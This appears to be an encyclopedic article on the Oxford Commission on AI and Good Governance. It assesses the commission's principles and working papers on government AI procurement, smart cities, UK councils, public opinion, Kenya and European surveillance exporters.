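# The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance and its reports on AI in public administration

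## The commission, its members and its four principles

The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance (OxCAIGG) was a group of academics, former diplomats, lawyers and technology executives who advised governments on buying and using artificial intelligence. The Oxford Internet Institute, a social science department at the University of Oxford that studies the internet, launched it in late July 2020 and planned to run it for eighteen months. As a university project, it could not compel anyone to give evidence, and its recommendations were not binding on governments. It produced seven working papers, two opinion articles and a final report, *AI in the Public Service* (2021).

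The commission used the phrase "public service AI" for systems that public bodies use to make decisions, deliver services or run their own offices. It mainly meant machine learning, in which programs find patterns in past data and apply them to new cases. A public body might use such a program to sort emergency calls by urgency or to pick out benefit claims that look fraudulent. The commission's main practical concern was procurement, the process by which a public body specifies, tenders for, buys and contracts goods or services, including software licences. The commission defined good governance as the ability of public agencies to provide for the public good efficiently, effectively and sustainably. That definition does not include fairness or legality, although much of what the commission later asked for concerns one or the other.

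### People, money and method

Philip Howard, then director of the institute, chaired the commission. He studies the effects of digital media on politics. The secretary was Lisa-Maria Neudert, a doctoral student at the institute who researched disinformation. The two wrote the paper that set the commission's agenda.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *New Commission to Address AI and Good Governance in Public Policy* (2020) listed nine commissioners at the launch. The final report lists ten, adding Rumman Chowdhury, who by December 2021 ran Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. It is not clear when she joined. Hertford College's *Principal-Elect appointed to new AI and governance commission* (2020) counted ten commissioners on launch day, so the institute may already have planned a tenth seat that it had not yet filled or announced.

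Chowdhury came from industry, as did Joanna Shields, chief executive of the company BenevolentAI and a former UK minister for internet safety and security. Two more commissioners had been diplomats. Tom Fletcher had advised three British prime ministers on foreign policy and served as ambassador to Lebanon, and Julian King had been ambassador to Ireland and to France before he became the last British member of the European Commission. The lawyers were Howard Rosen, a solicitor in international commercial and finance law, and Weixing Shen, dean of the law school at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The computer scientists were Wendy Hall, a professor at Southampton who chaired the Ada Lovelace Institute, and Yuichiro Anzai, who chaired the Japanese government's council on AI strategy. The social researchers were Howard himself and Safiya Noble of the University of California, Los Angeles, whose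 book *Algorithms of Oppression* deals with racism in search engines.

Five of the ten commissioners held British honours and a sixth was a professor at Oxford. The other four worked in the United States, Japan and China. None held a post in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, so the commissioners' description of the group in their foreword as drawn from around the world is only partly true. None of the ten biographies mentions experience of buying a computer system for a public body. The commission had to get that expertise from outside, for instance from the officials in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore whom one of its researchers interviewed.

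Howard gave up the directorship of the Oxford Internet Institute partway through the commission's work. Victoria Nash was due to succeed him in September 2021 but took over on 26 March. The institute explained in *Announcing the OII's next Director* (2021) that he wanted more time to help governments and civil society tackle Covid disinformation. The commission's final report still lists him as a commissioner, and as director of Oxford's Programme on Democracy and Technology, but not as chair.

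Private foundations funded the commission. In July 2020 it thanked the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundation, and by December 2021 it also thanked the Adessium Foundation, Civitates and Luminate. It gave no sums on either occasion. It also stated that its conclusions did not necessarily reflect the views of the university, the funders or individual commissioners. Including the commissioners is a little odd, since they jointly signed the foreword to the same report, and it leaves unclear how far any one of them supported a given recommendation.

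The commission reported holding eight calls with experts from industry, civil society and the public sector, and four round tables at which the commissioners met technical advisers. It also presented its work to senior policymakers and answered calls for evidence from national and multilateral agencies. The final report does not list the experts or the submissions, so outsiders cannot trace its recommendations to particular conversations. It is nineteen pages long, and the commissioners stated that it was not a literature review, so readers have to rely mostly on the working papers for evidence. In 2020 the commission also planned a "rapid response" service for officials who needed help at politically sensitive moments, but the plan seems to have lapsed, as the commission's list of activities from 2021 does not include such a service.

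Eighteen months from July 2020 would have run to January 2022, which may be why some accounts date the commission to that year. Its output appears to have stopped sooner, as the dates that seem to belong to its publications on the Programme on Democracy and Technology's website end with the final report on 13 December 2021. The Oxford Internet Institute offered the Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, French and Spanish translations that same day, in *Political and civic action needed to ensure good governance* (2021). If the website's dates do match the papers, the last two working papers came out on 17 November and 2 December, and the commissioners were probably drafting their recommendations before all of the research was public.

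### The founding paper

Neudert and Howard (2020) called *Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance* a thinkpiece, a fair label for a fifteen-page paper with 21 references and no new data. They began by arguing that, over the past century, authority over government decisions moved from the "street level" of local offices to the "system level" of centralised national services, and that AI would now move it to an "algorithm level".

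They were unsure how this would affect officials. Front-line staff and their managers might lose discretion because they could not follow how a system had reached its result, but whoever has to evaluate and control the system might gain power. They expected mostly problems for citizens. An algorithm can produce an arbitrary decision that the person affected has no adequate legal means to contest. It can also discriminate against groups that existing law does not protect, and make it hard to tell who was responsible.

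The paper includes a chart of fourteen areas in which governments used AI or might use it in the future, from sentencing and asylum decisions to shipping schedules. The chart does not distinguish current uses from potential ones, so it does not show how much AI governments were using in 2020.

Neudert and Howard then set out four principles: inclusive design, informed procurement, purposeful implementation and persistent accountability. The principles follow the life of a system, from its design to the years after a public body begins using it.

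They proposed inclusive design as a remedy for bias. A system learns bias when its data represent some groups badly, or when the data are accurate but record an unjust past. Their example, from the private sector, is an algorithm for credit limits that disadvantages women because lenders used to favour men. The paper has no worked case from a public agency. They wanted agencies to check data sets for such flaws and correct them, and they wanted the public to be able to see how a system was designed. They extended the principle to the people who build the systems, because they thought diverse teams were less likely to build in bias, and complained that a few American companies with mostly white and male leadership dominated the field. They left open which policies would make the use of public and private data more inclusive, and how to bring other voices into design. They acknowledged that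 many guidelines on bias already existed and that developers often did not follow them, and it is not obvious that a principle restating those guidelines would change this.

The principle of informed procurement addresses governments' lack of knowledge about the AI they buy. Suppliers often keep their algorithms secret, and many governments have nobody who could evaluate them even if they were public. Neudert and Howard worried that consultancies and IT firms would sell governments unsuitable technology, or that governments would build inadequate systems of their own. They argued that a purchase should not go ahead without a full understanding of where the data came from, what the model produces and how the supplier is governed. Taken literally, this would stop many purchases, since they also described these technologies as extremely difficult to evaluate. It seems better to read it as an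 argument for training and hiring. They left it to the commission's later work to determine how to give administrations the necessary skills and what rules would make suppliers behave well.

Purposeful implementation covers what happens once the agency has the system. Staff need training, the new software has to work with the old, and someone has to decide what the system may do alone. Neudert and Howard found little guidance on that last point. Agencies often keep a "human in the loop", a person who supervises the system and steps in when a result looks wrong, but there is no settled rule for when they can dispense with that person, or for whose decision stands when the person and the system disagree. They also found little evidence on whether decisions made with AI turn out better or worse than those people make unaided. They understate the importance of this gap. Without such evidence,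 an agency cannot tell whether it has a good reason to use AI for a given task, which is one of the questions they left open.

Persistent accountability means that agencies keep checking a system after launch. Neudert and Howard wanted them to evaluate systems regularly for unexpected harm and new opportunities. They suggested outside audits, logs of what the system does, and a duty on governments and suppliers to disclose major updates, bug fixes and security breaches. Explanations could come in tiers, so that anyone operating a tool understands its basic functions and the government's technical experts understand it in more depth. They also wanted systems to show "at all times" how and why a model had behaved as it did, which nobody could achieve for large neural networks in 2020. They did not settle how to audit or measure social impact.

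Weeks later, in August 2020, there was an outcry in Britain over the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had used to set grades for A-levels, the main school-leaving qualification. Julian King raised the case in an interview for the Portulans Institute's *Better Governance for Disruptive Artificial Intelligence* (2020). According to an Ada Lovelace Institute analysis that the interviewer cited, Ofqual had developed the system mostly transparently and with some accountability, but its accuracy was poor. So a public body can be fairly open and still make bad decisions. None of the four principles mentions accuracy, though public bodies could test for it under both informed procurement and persistent accountability.

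### How the wording changed by 2021

The final report sets out the principles twice, and the two versions differ.

| Stage | Founding paper (2020) | Final report, summary (2021) | Final report, principles chapter (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Inclusive | Inclusive | Inclusive |
| Procurement | Informed | Guided by an informed public agency | Transparent |
| Implementation | Purposeful | Purposeful | Informed |
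| Accountability | Persistent | Persistent | "Accountable", without "persistent" |

"Informed" and "transparent" procurement are different demands, since an agency can publish a contract without understanding it. But under "transparent" procurement, the principles chapter calls for an assessment of risks and benefits and does not mention publishing anything, so the meaning is still close to "informed". The change to implementation loses more. Under "informed" implementation, the chapter calls for staff training in subjects such as bias and explainability, and it drops the earlier question of whether AI suits the task at all. The explanation of design has also changed. In 2020 Neudert and Howard wanted the public to see how systems were designed, whereas in 2021 the commissioners wanted the experience of public sector experts to inform the design.

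The commission gave no reason for these changes. They look like loose editing rather than a change of mind, because the recommendations chapter, one page later, returns to the four phrases of 2020. The 2020 phrases are the ones to use when citing the commission. Still, a public body that took its checklist from the principles chapter alone would end up with a slightly different and weaker one.

### What the commission made of the pandemic

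The founding paper treated its subject as urgent because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Neudert and Howard listed three uses of AI against the virus: contact-tracing apps, the modelling of risks and outbreaks, and the enforcement of lockdowns. They argued that an emergency creates a sudden need for such tools when governments are in no position to judge what they are being offered. They wrote that even the most advanced democracies had struggled to fit the tools to national law and public expectations. To support their claim that the pandemic had exposed weak government capacity, they cited their own article "AI can battle coronavirus, but privacy shouldn't be a casualty", published by TechCrunch earlier in 2020. The commission's final report similarly describes a "rapid influx of AI solutions" whose suitability and legitimacy were hard to assess.

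In the founding paper, Neudert and Howard wrote that governments less concerned with privacy, surveillance and data protection had used AI against COVID-19 "with some success". They named no country and gave no figure or reference.

The founding paper may have been referring to measures that the press reported in the spring of 2020. The Markup, a news outlet, reported that China required citizens to use an app that gave them a colour-coded score, that Israel had authorised its security agency to monitor infected people through phone data, and that Lombardy was using phone data to see whether people were obeying the lockdown. Israel and Italy are democracies, so the contrast between scrupulous democracies and other countries was less clear than the founding paper implies. Human Rights Watch's *Big Data Could Undermine Covid-19 Response* (2020) described complaints in Israel that the authorities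 were wrongly confining people to their homes because of inaccurate location data, and called the value of big data against the virus uncertain at best. Human Rights Watch is an advocacy group that was writing in April 2020, and complaints don't establish an error rate, but the founding paper offers less evidence that such measures worked.

It is also doubtful whether most of these tools were AI. A typical contact-tracing app records which other phones have been nearby and alerts the owner if one of their users later tests positive, which it can do with a fixed rule about distance and time. Checking whether a phone has left its owner's home doesn't require machine learning either. Many outbreak models are based on even older ideas. The Robert Koch Institute in Berlin, for example, used a version of the SIR model, a set of equations that describes how people go from susceptible to infected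 to recovered, and adjusted it for lockdowns and quarantine. Developers can add machine learning to any of these tools, but none of them requires it.

Later evaluations do not fit the founding paper's sentence well. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Wymant and colleagues estimated that the contact-tracing app for England and Wales prevented about 284,000 cases by one method and about 594,000 by another in roughly its first three months, from late September 2020. The estimates differ widely, and both rest on modelling or on comparisons between areas with more and fewer users. But the app kept its contact records on people's own phones, in a democracy with data protection law, and its basic method was not AI.

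Software that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest scans is a much clearer case of AI. In a 2021 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Roberts and colleagues examined 62 studies that used machine learning to detect the disease, or predict its course, from X-rays and CT scans. They found none of the models fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods, biased data or both. This is better evidence for the commission's case on procurement than anything in the founding paper, since a health ministry offered one of these models in 2020 would have needed its own experts to find the flaws.

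## How governments buy and run AI: smart cities and UK councils

The commission published its most detailed advice on buying and running AI in April 2021, in two working papers by doctoral students at the Oxford Internet Institute. Godofredo Ramizo Jr's *Practical Lessons for Government AI Projects* (2021) covers "smart city" projects, in which governments use sensors, data and software to manage things like traffic and street lighting. Thomas Vogl's *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* (2021) is about councils in the United Kingdom. Both men thought a government gets a better deal from suppliers if it employs people who understand the technology. That is plausible, but they relied more on officials' accounts and a few cases than on measurements.

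### Four types of smart city project

Ramizo first reviewed the literature, with particular attention to Asia, and then questioned Hong Kong's Office of the Government Chief Information Officer, the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation and Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech). According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers propose new framework for AI governance* (2021), the review covered 103 sources and he interviewed three officials.

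He sorted projects by their resources and their importance. The resources he meant were money, officials who understand data and AI, and enough cohesion for a project to survive changes within the government. A project is important if its failure would derail a basic function of government or damage a critical national interest.

| Type | Resources | Importance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformer | High | High | Songdo, South Korea |
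| Steward | High | Lower | Hong Kong's open city data |
| Aspirant | Low | High | New Clark City, Philippines |
| Adventurer | Low | Lower | New Delhi's smart street lights; the smart city plan for Bilaspur, India |

South Korea built Songdo, a 600-hectare city on reclaimed land, to attract the Asian operations of foreign firms. A reformer project like this has in-house experts who can examine a supplier's contract, but Ramizo warned that it can become too big to fail. Songdo has received heavy funding since 2003 despite disappointing occupancy. He attributed the poor occupancy largely to China, which joined the World Trade Organisation and attracted the kind of investment that the Korean planners had counted on. But China joined in 2001, two years before that funding began, so the planners had some warning.

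Hong Kong's government gives companies constantly updated data on city life, such as how people move around, hoping to encourage digital entrepreneurs. Little is lost if few appear. Officials mainly need to avoid doing harm, and their in-house specialists anonymise the data.

The Philippine government wants New Clark City to relieve the overcrowded capital and to serve as a back-up seat of government in a disaster, but it has acknowledged that it lacks the money and expertise the project needs. It planned to rely on outside consultants and to find private funders for at least 60% of the cost. Ramizo thought officials in this position would find it harder to resist private interests.

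New Delhi's street lights carry air sensors and dim automatically to save energy, which is useful but hardly essential. In Bilaspur, the national government told planners to spend nothing on infrastructure and to propose only information technology, so in 2016 they proposed a city-wide digital system covering electricity, water, health care and much else. The municipal commissioner considered it irrelevant to a city that lacked basic services and conventional transport.

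The classification could help an official think through a new project, but it is not a finding, because Ramizo did not score any project on either scale. He also acknowledged that outsiders can't easily judge how much a project matters to a government. A system that ran Bilaspur's water and health care would seem important by his own definition, yet he put it with the less important projects. Several of the examples also don't clearly involve AI. Publishing data isn't AI, a street light can dim with a simple sensor, and Songdo is largely a property development.

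Yigitcanlar, David and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Local Governments*, catalogued 262 uses of AI by 170 local governments around the world, recording the technology, service and year for each. Of these uses, 45 were in the UK. They relied on what governments had put online. Their first searches, on Google, found no Chinese cases, but a second search on Baidu, a Chinese search engine, found 62. The catalogue does not record whether the systems worked, so it can't be used to test Ramizo's advice.

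### Ramizo's five lessons

Ramizo told officials to choose an appropriate solution, assess it in stages, strengthen their bargaining position, make the project sustainable, and protect data.

An appropriate solution may not involve AI. Jakarta's government wanted to predict which areas would flood, and it adopted free software that maps flooding from residents' Twitter posts rather than installing expensive sensors. Ramizo also wanted officials to consult the people who would use a service. His example is a series of meetings in Hong Kong that gathered views from "various industry and business sectors", which seems to leave out most residents.

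Assessment starts with a feasibility study by in-house experts, because outside advisers may not be objective. The government then writes clear specifications, treats a supplier's bid as binding, runs a pilot, and checks quality at each milestone and again after launch. Malaysia's agency replaces systems piece by piece after long pilots. If officials dismantle the old system and the new one fails, the public loses the service.

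Ramizo's advice on bargaining is the most useful part of the paper. His main worry was vendor lock-in, where a buyer depends on one supplier because its proprietary technology makes switching costly. Suppose a city buys traffic sensors that work only with the same company's software. If the software disappoints, the city has to replace the sensors too, which gives the company leverage when the contract comes up for renewal. Ramizo advised officials to include a clause in the original contract requiring the supplier to use standard technologies, or at least ones that work with other products on the market. He also advised them to check that they could expand or shrink the system affordably. He thought aspirant projects were most at risk of lock-in, since their officials may not recognise terms that tie them to one company.

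Two other suggestions came from his interview with GovTech. Agencies can share a blacklist of companies that break agreements or supply inferior systems, so that a company that treats one agency badly risks losing business with all of them. They can also combine their needs in a bulk tender and ask for discounts. Both suggestions require agencies to coordinate, which is probably easier in a city state than in a country with hundreds of councils. Bulk tenders also fit poorly with Ramizo's advice to help start-ups and smaller firms compete, because a small firm may be unable to supply a whole government. He did not discuss this problem, or how a company might appeal against a blacklisting.

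A government that can build things itself depends less on any supplier. During the pandemic, GovTech's engineers took a depth-sensing camera from one company and a thermal chip from another, connected them with a circuit board and 3D-printed the remaining parts. They then used deep learning, a form of machine learning, to make the device work as a thermal camera. Ramizo gave no figures for its cost or accuracy. In general, however, he advised buying a ready-made product if it is cost-effective, especially where a project involves a lot of hardware.

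Most of this requires skilled staff, so he treated talent as part of making projects sustainable. He reported that Malaysia went from fewer than 100 data scientists in 2014 to about 14,000 in 2020, though the number presumably depends heavily on who counts as a data scientist. He also wanted governments to decide in advance when to abandon a failing project, and to have several senior supporters for a good one in case its champion leaves office.

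Ramizo's advice on data was mostly conventional, such as anonymising and encrypting it. But he also wrote that it may not be productive for governments to ask to see suppliers' algorithms, as long as suppliers justify the data they collect. Writing for the same commission that month, Vogl recommended contracts that require openness about how models are specified, so that councils can check them for consistency and fairness. The founding paper's principle of informed procurement is closer to Vogl's position. Vogl seems to be right about decisions on benefits or social care, which a council may have to explain to the person affected, but Ramizo's view is easier to defend for traffic lights.

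The three officials were describing their own governments' programmes and had little reason to dwell on failures. Ramizo chose agencies with a record of running such projects, so he had no first-hand account from a project like New Clark City, where by his own reasoning the risks are greatest. The lessons seem best read as tips from experienced practitioners, since he did not compare governments that followed them with governments that did not.

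### UK councils and their suppliers

Central government began cutting its grants to councils in 2010, and councils hoped that new technology would make up for some of the lost money. But the cuts also fell on the analysts who might have made the technology work. Vogl worried that councils would stop being "intelligent customers", meaning public bodies with enough in-house expertise to judge, negotiate and oversee what they buy. Central government had already had this problem after it outsourced much of its IT and lost the staff who could supervise large contracts. In 2011 a parliamentary committee called the result "a recipe for rip-offs".

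To show that councils might be going the same way, Vogl tabulated their spending through the Digital Marketplace, a government website where public bodies buy digital services.

| Year | Total (£ million) | Small and medium firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012/13 | 1.3 | 47% | 44% |
| 2013/14 | 8.4 | 67% | 25% |
| 2014/15 | 24.3 | 65% | 31% |
| 2015/16 | 28.5 | 60% | 37% |
| 2016/17 | 41.1 | 55% | 44% |
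| 2017/18 | 60.6 | 49% | 49% |
| 2018/19 | 92.8 | 45% | 49% |
| 2019/20 | 143.6 | 39% | 58% |

The large firms' share fell from 44% to 25% in the second year, then rose to 58% by the end of the period. Smaller firms' sales also grew, from about £5.6 million in 2013/14 to about £56 million in 2019/20, calculated from their share of the total, but large firms' sales grew faster.

The table covers digital purchases in general and does not show how much was spent on AI. Vogl acknowledged this and called the figures illustrative. Councils also sign contracts outside the Marketplace, and some of the early growth may just reflect councils moving existing purchases onto a new website. Vogl had better evidence of supplier power from the innovation charity Nesta, which found that public bodies may have to pay extra for data about services they outsource, or be unable to get it at all.

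Vogl estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of UK councils were using some form of AI in 2020, but warned that this was "by no means definitive". He drew on freedom of information requests that the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University sent to 423 local authorities. He wrote that reports in *The Guardian* had found similar numbers, but the headlines of the two articles he cited give higher figures of one in three councils and nearly half. Those headlines refer to "algorithms", a wider category than AI, which may explain some of the difference.

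### What helps and hinders councils

Vogl identified three challenges: poor data, badly defined problems, and suppliers who do not know the area. He wrote that in-house capacity, collaboration and transparency help.

One of his cases involves most of them. Several London boroughs took part in a pilot to predict which homes were "houses in multiple occupation", the official term for homes that several households share. Landlords often need a licence for these homes. Inspectors cannot visit every address, so a list of those likely to be unlicensed would save them time.

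A model builds such a list by finding features that distinguish known shared houses from ordinary homes, so it needs records of both. The boroughs first had to combine records from different departments. Many lacked a common property identifier, and staff had entered addresses inconsistently, so it was hard to tell which records referred to the same building. One borough knew of only about thirty shared houses, too few to train a model. The boroughs also had not collected data on properties that were definitely not shared houses, because nobody had thought it relevant. The first phase did not produce successful predictions.

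A company had built the model from the data it requested. One data scientist on the project said that the company, through no fault of its own, "didn't have the detailed knowledge of the borough". Later, in-house data scientists at one of the boroughs built their own model. They asked housing staff which features mattered and which properties to use for training and testing, and got much better results.

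Vogl attributes the first model's problems to the choice of data as well as its quality. The case fits that explanation, but he took it from earlier studies and gave no accuracy figures for either model. The in-house team could also learn from the first attempt. Inspectors used the new predictions alongside their own knowledge and phone calls from the public, so it is unclear how much the model added.

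More data would not always have helped. Researchers at What Works for Children's Social Care, an independent research body, tried to predict which children would be referred to social services again or need more serious intervention, and their models performed poorly. Pooling records from several councils would have added noise as well as information, because councils use different thresholds and interpret the same fields differently.

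Manchester City Council did better because it had a clear goal. It needed to identify "troubled families" to take part in a government programme that paid by results, so it built a shared database to find them. This gave it a first success that was easy to measure, though it didn't show that the families were helped.

The other cases are mostly about what councils can do themselves or together. One council bought a chatbot for planning applications expecting an avatar that could talk to anybody, but staff had to hand-code the sequence of steps behind its answers. Thirteen councils researched chatbots together and decided that waste and recycling was the best place to start, because residents ask many simple questions about them and the service is much the same everywhere. Another authority built its own data tools because it did not want a "black box" that its staff could not explain.

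Vogl collected no new data. He combined academic studies, reports and press coverage, some of it about data science or software in general. Several of the quotations about the shared houses and the chatbot come from his earlier research with Oxford colleagues, so that research does not independently confirm the commission's paper. He was also mainly interested in projects that had lasted. Finding out whether in-house staff or collaboration made the difference would require checking how often abandoned projects had them too.

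He made six recommendations, most of them addressed to central government and national bodies:

- minimum mandatory data standards, with money for cleaning up data
- a mandatory process for defining problems and evaluating projects
- an enforceable standard for suppliers, with more flexible procurement
- dedicated funding so that councils can buy AI intelligently and develop their own
- a formal mechanism for collaboration across all councils
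- a platform listing every council's IT projects

Vogl did not estimate the cost of any of these recommendations. New mandatory standards would burden councils that had just been through a decade of cuts, so the first three recommendations probably depend on the funding in the fourth.

### Councils and AI in 2025 and 2026

Many more councils now use AI, though it is hard to say how many more. In the Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025), 95% of the English councils that responded were using or exploring AI. The association, which represents councils, had answers from 104 of 317, including about thirty carried over unchanged from its 2024 survey. It cautioned that the results do not represent all councils. Just over half of the respondents said they were at the beginning of their work with AI.

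This 95% isn't directly comparable with Vogl's estimate of a fifth to a quarter, because it includes councils that were only exploring AI, and because the most common type by far was generative AI, which produces text or images and which councils were hardly using in 2020. Among the councils using or exploring AI, only about 12% reported first deploying it in 2020 or earlier, which is lower than Vogl's estimate. The Local Government Association noticed that respondents were thinking mainly of recent tools, so some may have left out older predictive systems.

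Larger councils seem to be further ahead. In a survey of 37 county and unitary authorities, reported in UKAuthority's *County councils face barriers in deploying AI*, 85% said they had been using AI. Blaha, Shorr and colleagues (2025) found less progress in *AI Readiness of UK Local Authorities 2025*, which used public documents to score 208 UK councils from one to five. More than 80% of England's non-metropolitan district councils scored below three, the level for early pilots, for their use of AI. Councils that publish little may have scored too low, and those that answer surveys about AI are probably keener on it than most, so the actual level of use is likely to be somewhere between the two findings.

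Councils have continued to depend on suppliers. Of the councils using or exploring AI in the association's survey, 68% were paying outside suppliers for it or in the process of buying it, up from 63% in the original survey. Of those councils, 61% had at least moderate difficulty understanding how AI was embedded in a product and 58% had at least moderate difficulty knowing how to evaluate one, both of which are skills an intelligent customer needs.

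For *AI in Local Government*, Fenning (2026) reviewed 101 published case studies and interviewed 35 people from councils and other organisations. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, was the most frequently named product in the case studies. One interviewee said that AI in local government "basically means Copilot". Councils already had Microsoft subscriptions, so they could add Copilot with little procurement work. This means a council can become more dependent on a supplier without comparing it with others. A count of case studies doesn't measure market share. Some interviewees expected councils to cut back on Copilot licences at renewal.

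An officer told Fenning that salespeople were asking for £200,000 a year, and all of the council's data, for untested systems that would supposedly prevent falls in social care. Another worried that suppliers would add AI to software the council already used, with no way to opt out. Ramizo and Vogl wrote mostly about governments that decide to buy an AI system, and their advice is less useful when a supplier adds AI through an update. Some councils have renegotiated contracts to keep control of their data, and Fenning recommended shorter contracts and interoperable systems, much as Ramizo had.

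There is still little good evidence on savings. Fenning found only twelve case studies with claimed or expected savings that a council could take out of its budget, and not all of those savings were clearly real. In the best examples, AI replaced something the council had bought from outside. Swindon Borough Council used to pay more than £600 for an easy-read version of a short document and now produces one for about ten pence. Where AI saves staff time, a council gets no money back unless it employs fewer people.

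Some of the support Vogl wanted now exists in voluntary form. The Local Government Association runs an AI network and publishes case studies, and MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026) describes drop-in sessions on AI ethics that the housing ministry held for councils across England. In June, Lepper's *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI* (2026) reported that the data protection regulator was preparing advice on buying AI. None of these is an enforceable standard for suppliers. ai@cam's *What does it take for local government to use AI well?* (2026), an account of a workshop with council staff, describes councils that can test a product in their own services but cannot find out how the supplier developed it or where it is likely to fail. It recommends common requirements for suppliers and shared testing to give councils more leverage.

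## Studies of public opinion, Kenya, surveillance exports and EU standards

Ramizo and Vogl wrote for officials who buy AI. The commission's other four working papers cover matters that a purchasing office can't control: what citizens expect of AI, whether the law protects them from it, what European companies sell to other governments, and who writes the technical rules for risky systems. All four are based mainly on existing surveys and documents.

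### What people expected of AI

*Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) compares attitudes around the world using the 2019 World Risk Poll, a survey by the polling company Gallup and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. Interviewers spoke to 154,195 people in 142 countries, at least 1,000 in each, by telephone or face to face. They described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions" and asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years.

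| Region | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Neither, or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 59% | 11% | 30% |
| Africa | 41% | 31% | 28% |
| North America | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| Middle East | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Europe | 38% | 43% | 20% |
| Southeast Asia | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Central Asia | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| South Asia | 31% | 33% | 36% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 26% | 49% | 25% |

Worldwide, 40% of poll respondents expected AI mostly to help and 30% expected it mostly to harm. Neudert and colleagues concluded that people globally are concerned about the risks of AI, which is more negative than these results justify. They also wrote that people in South and East Asia were much more likely to expect benefit. That is true of East Asia, but in South Asia slightly more people expected harm than help. Earlier in the paper, they described South Asian opinion as evenly split, which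 fits their table.

The regional averages are weighted by population, so the East Asian figures mostly reflect China, where 59% expected AI to help and 9% expected it to harm. The East Asian average isn't a good guide to opinion in Japan or South Korea.

Views also differed by occupation. Forty-seven percent of executives and officials in business or government expected AI mostly to help, compared with 35% of construction and manufacturing workers. If this holds within countries, the people who decide to use AI are more hopeful than many of the people it will affect. But the comparison pools all 142 countries, and some jobs are much more common in some regions than in others, so part of the difference may come from where people live.

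The poll is large and covers many countries that researchers rarely survey. Its main weakness for the commission's purposes is that the question is about thinking machines in general and doesn't mention government. Someone might fear robots and still be content for a council to sort planning applications with software. Neudert and colleagues therefore went beyond their data when they predicted that public agencies in many countries would struggle to convince voters that machine learning is worthwhile. They acknowledged that the poll included few questions about technology and could not explain why regions differed.

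The samples also differ in quality. The median response rate was 6% in North America and 80% in Middle and Western Africa. Weighting by age and gender partly corrects for nonresponse, but not for differences in attitude between people who talk to pollsters and people who don't. Interviewing ended on 17 January 2020, before most people had heard of COVID-19 and almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

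Some of the regional contrast seems to have lasted. In the Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, 50% of Americans and 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew's question, too, was about AI in general, so the results don't show what people think of AI in public services.

### Kenya's plans for AI

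Kenya's government shared the optimism of many African respondents. In February 2018 it set up a task force on AI and blockchain, a technology for keeping a shared record of transactions that no single party can quietly change. The task force issued its 123-page report in July 2019. *Old Cracks, New Tech* (Nyabola, 2021) compared the report with Kenya's politics and the country's record on technology.

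The task force considered corruption the main obstacle to Kenya's development. It hoped blockchain would expose corruption by letting outsiders check public transactions. It had less to say about AI, which it thought might shorten waits for medical triage, improve drought forecasts and warn factories before a machine fails. Its two Kenyan examples of AI came from start-ups. Twiga Foods tracks farm produce on its way to market and uses the records to offer credit to small traders, and M-Shule sends schoolchildren lessons that adapt to their progress. To encourage such companies, the task force proposed "regulatory sandboxes", in which the government would suspend laws that might prevent a firm from testing its product.

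By May 2021 the government had begun to carry out only one of the recommendations, a single identity database called the Huduma Number. It wanted biometric data, such as fingerprints, from every resident over the age of six, and threatened to deny services to people who did not register. Members of minority groups sued, arguing that the existing identity system discriminated against them and that the new one would not correct this. According to Nyabola, the case forced the government to suspend the scheme and hurriedly pass a data protection law.

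This history explains much of her concern that AI may deepen divisions of identity. If officials have long refused papers to members of some group, those people will be missing from the database. If a government office then uses software to check the database before providing a service, the software will turn them away, even where a clerk might have made an exception. AI may also deepen class divisions, because many poor people in the countryside have no regular access to a phone or the internet, so a service like M-Shule may mostly help children who are already better off. Systems from abroad add another risk, since their developers often train them on foreign data and may not understand local politics.

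Nyabola thought AI could improve farming and industry, where it doesn't interfere with people's rights. But she wanted to leave room for a person to intervene when it is used in policing, surveillance and the media.

The evidence for her main argument is indirect. She acknowledged that she was mostly assessing policy, because the government had not yet done anything with AI whose results could be measured. Neither of her main examples involved AI. One was an identity database, and the other was the 2017 election, when the mobile networks officials relied on were unavailable and they had no alternative. Both cases make it plausible that Kenya's government would handle AI badly, but they don't show what AI adds to the problem.

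Her medical examples are more relevant, and they are mixed. At a rural health centre, researchers found that software could read cervical smears almost as accurately as highly trained experts. In another study, machine learning improved the identification of people at high risk of HIV. She objected that the groups most at risk change over time, so a model that treats young women as high-risk today may be wrong later. Researchers could partly fix this by retraining the model on newer data. Her complaint about ownership is harder to answer. Some university teams collected data from Kenyans without paying for it, then founded companies to sell what they had developed.

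She recommended a broader analysis of the political effects of AI in Kenya, including comparisons with other countries, and a review of the systems that companies and public bodies already used. She also called for legal research leading to legislation, especially on how the Data Protection Act applies to AI and blockchain, and for training so that Kenyan politicians and researchers could judge proposals for themselves. Most of this is preparatory work and would have given little immediate help to an official deciding on a particular system in 2021.

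In March 2025 Kenya's government launched a National AI Strategy for 2025 to 2030, built around digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. The strategy is not a statute, so it does not itself provide the legislation that Nyabola wanted.

### Surveillance systems from Europe

Kenya has also bought technology from IDEMIA, a French company that makes facial recognition systems. *Surveillance as a Service* (Au, 2021) examines IDEMIA among other European companies that help governments conduct mass surveillance.

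"Surveillance as a service" means that the supplier provides a complex surveillance system with a simple interface and continues to maintain and update it. Unlike Vogl's intelligent customer, the buyer doesn't need to understand the technology. The supplier also has a continuing role in what the buyer does. In a 2018 British lawsuit, four activists accused Gamma Group of selling spyware to governments and providing training and technical support during a crackdown.

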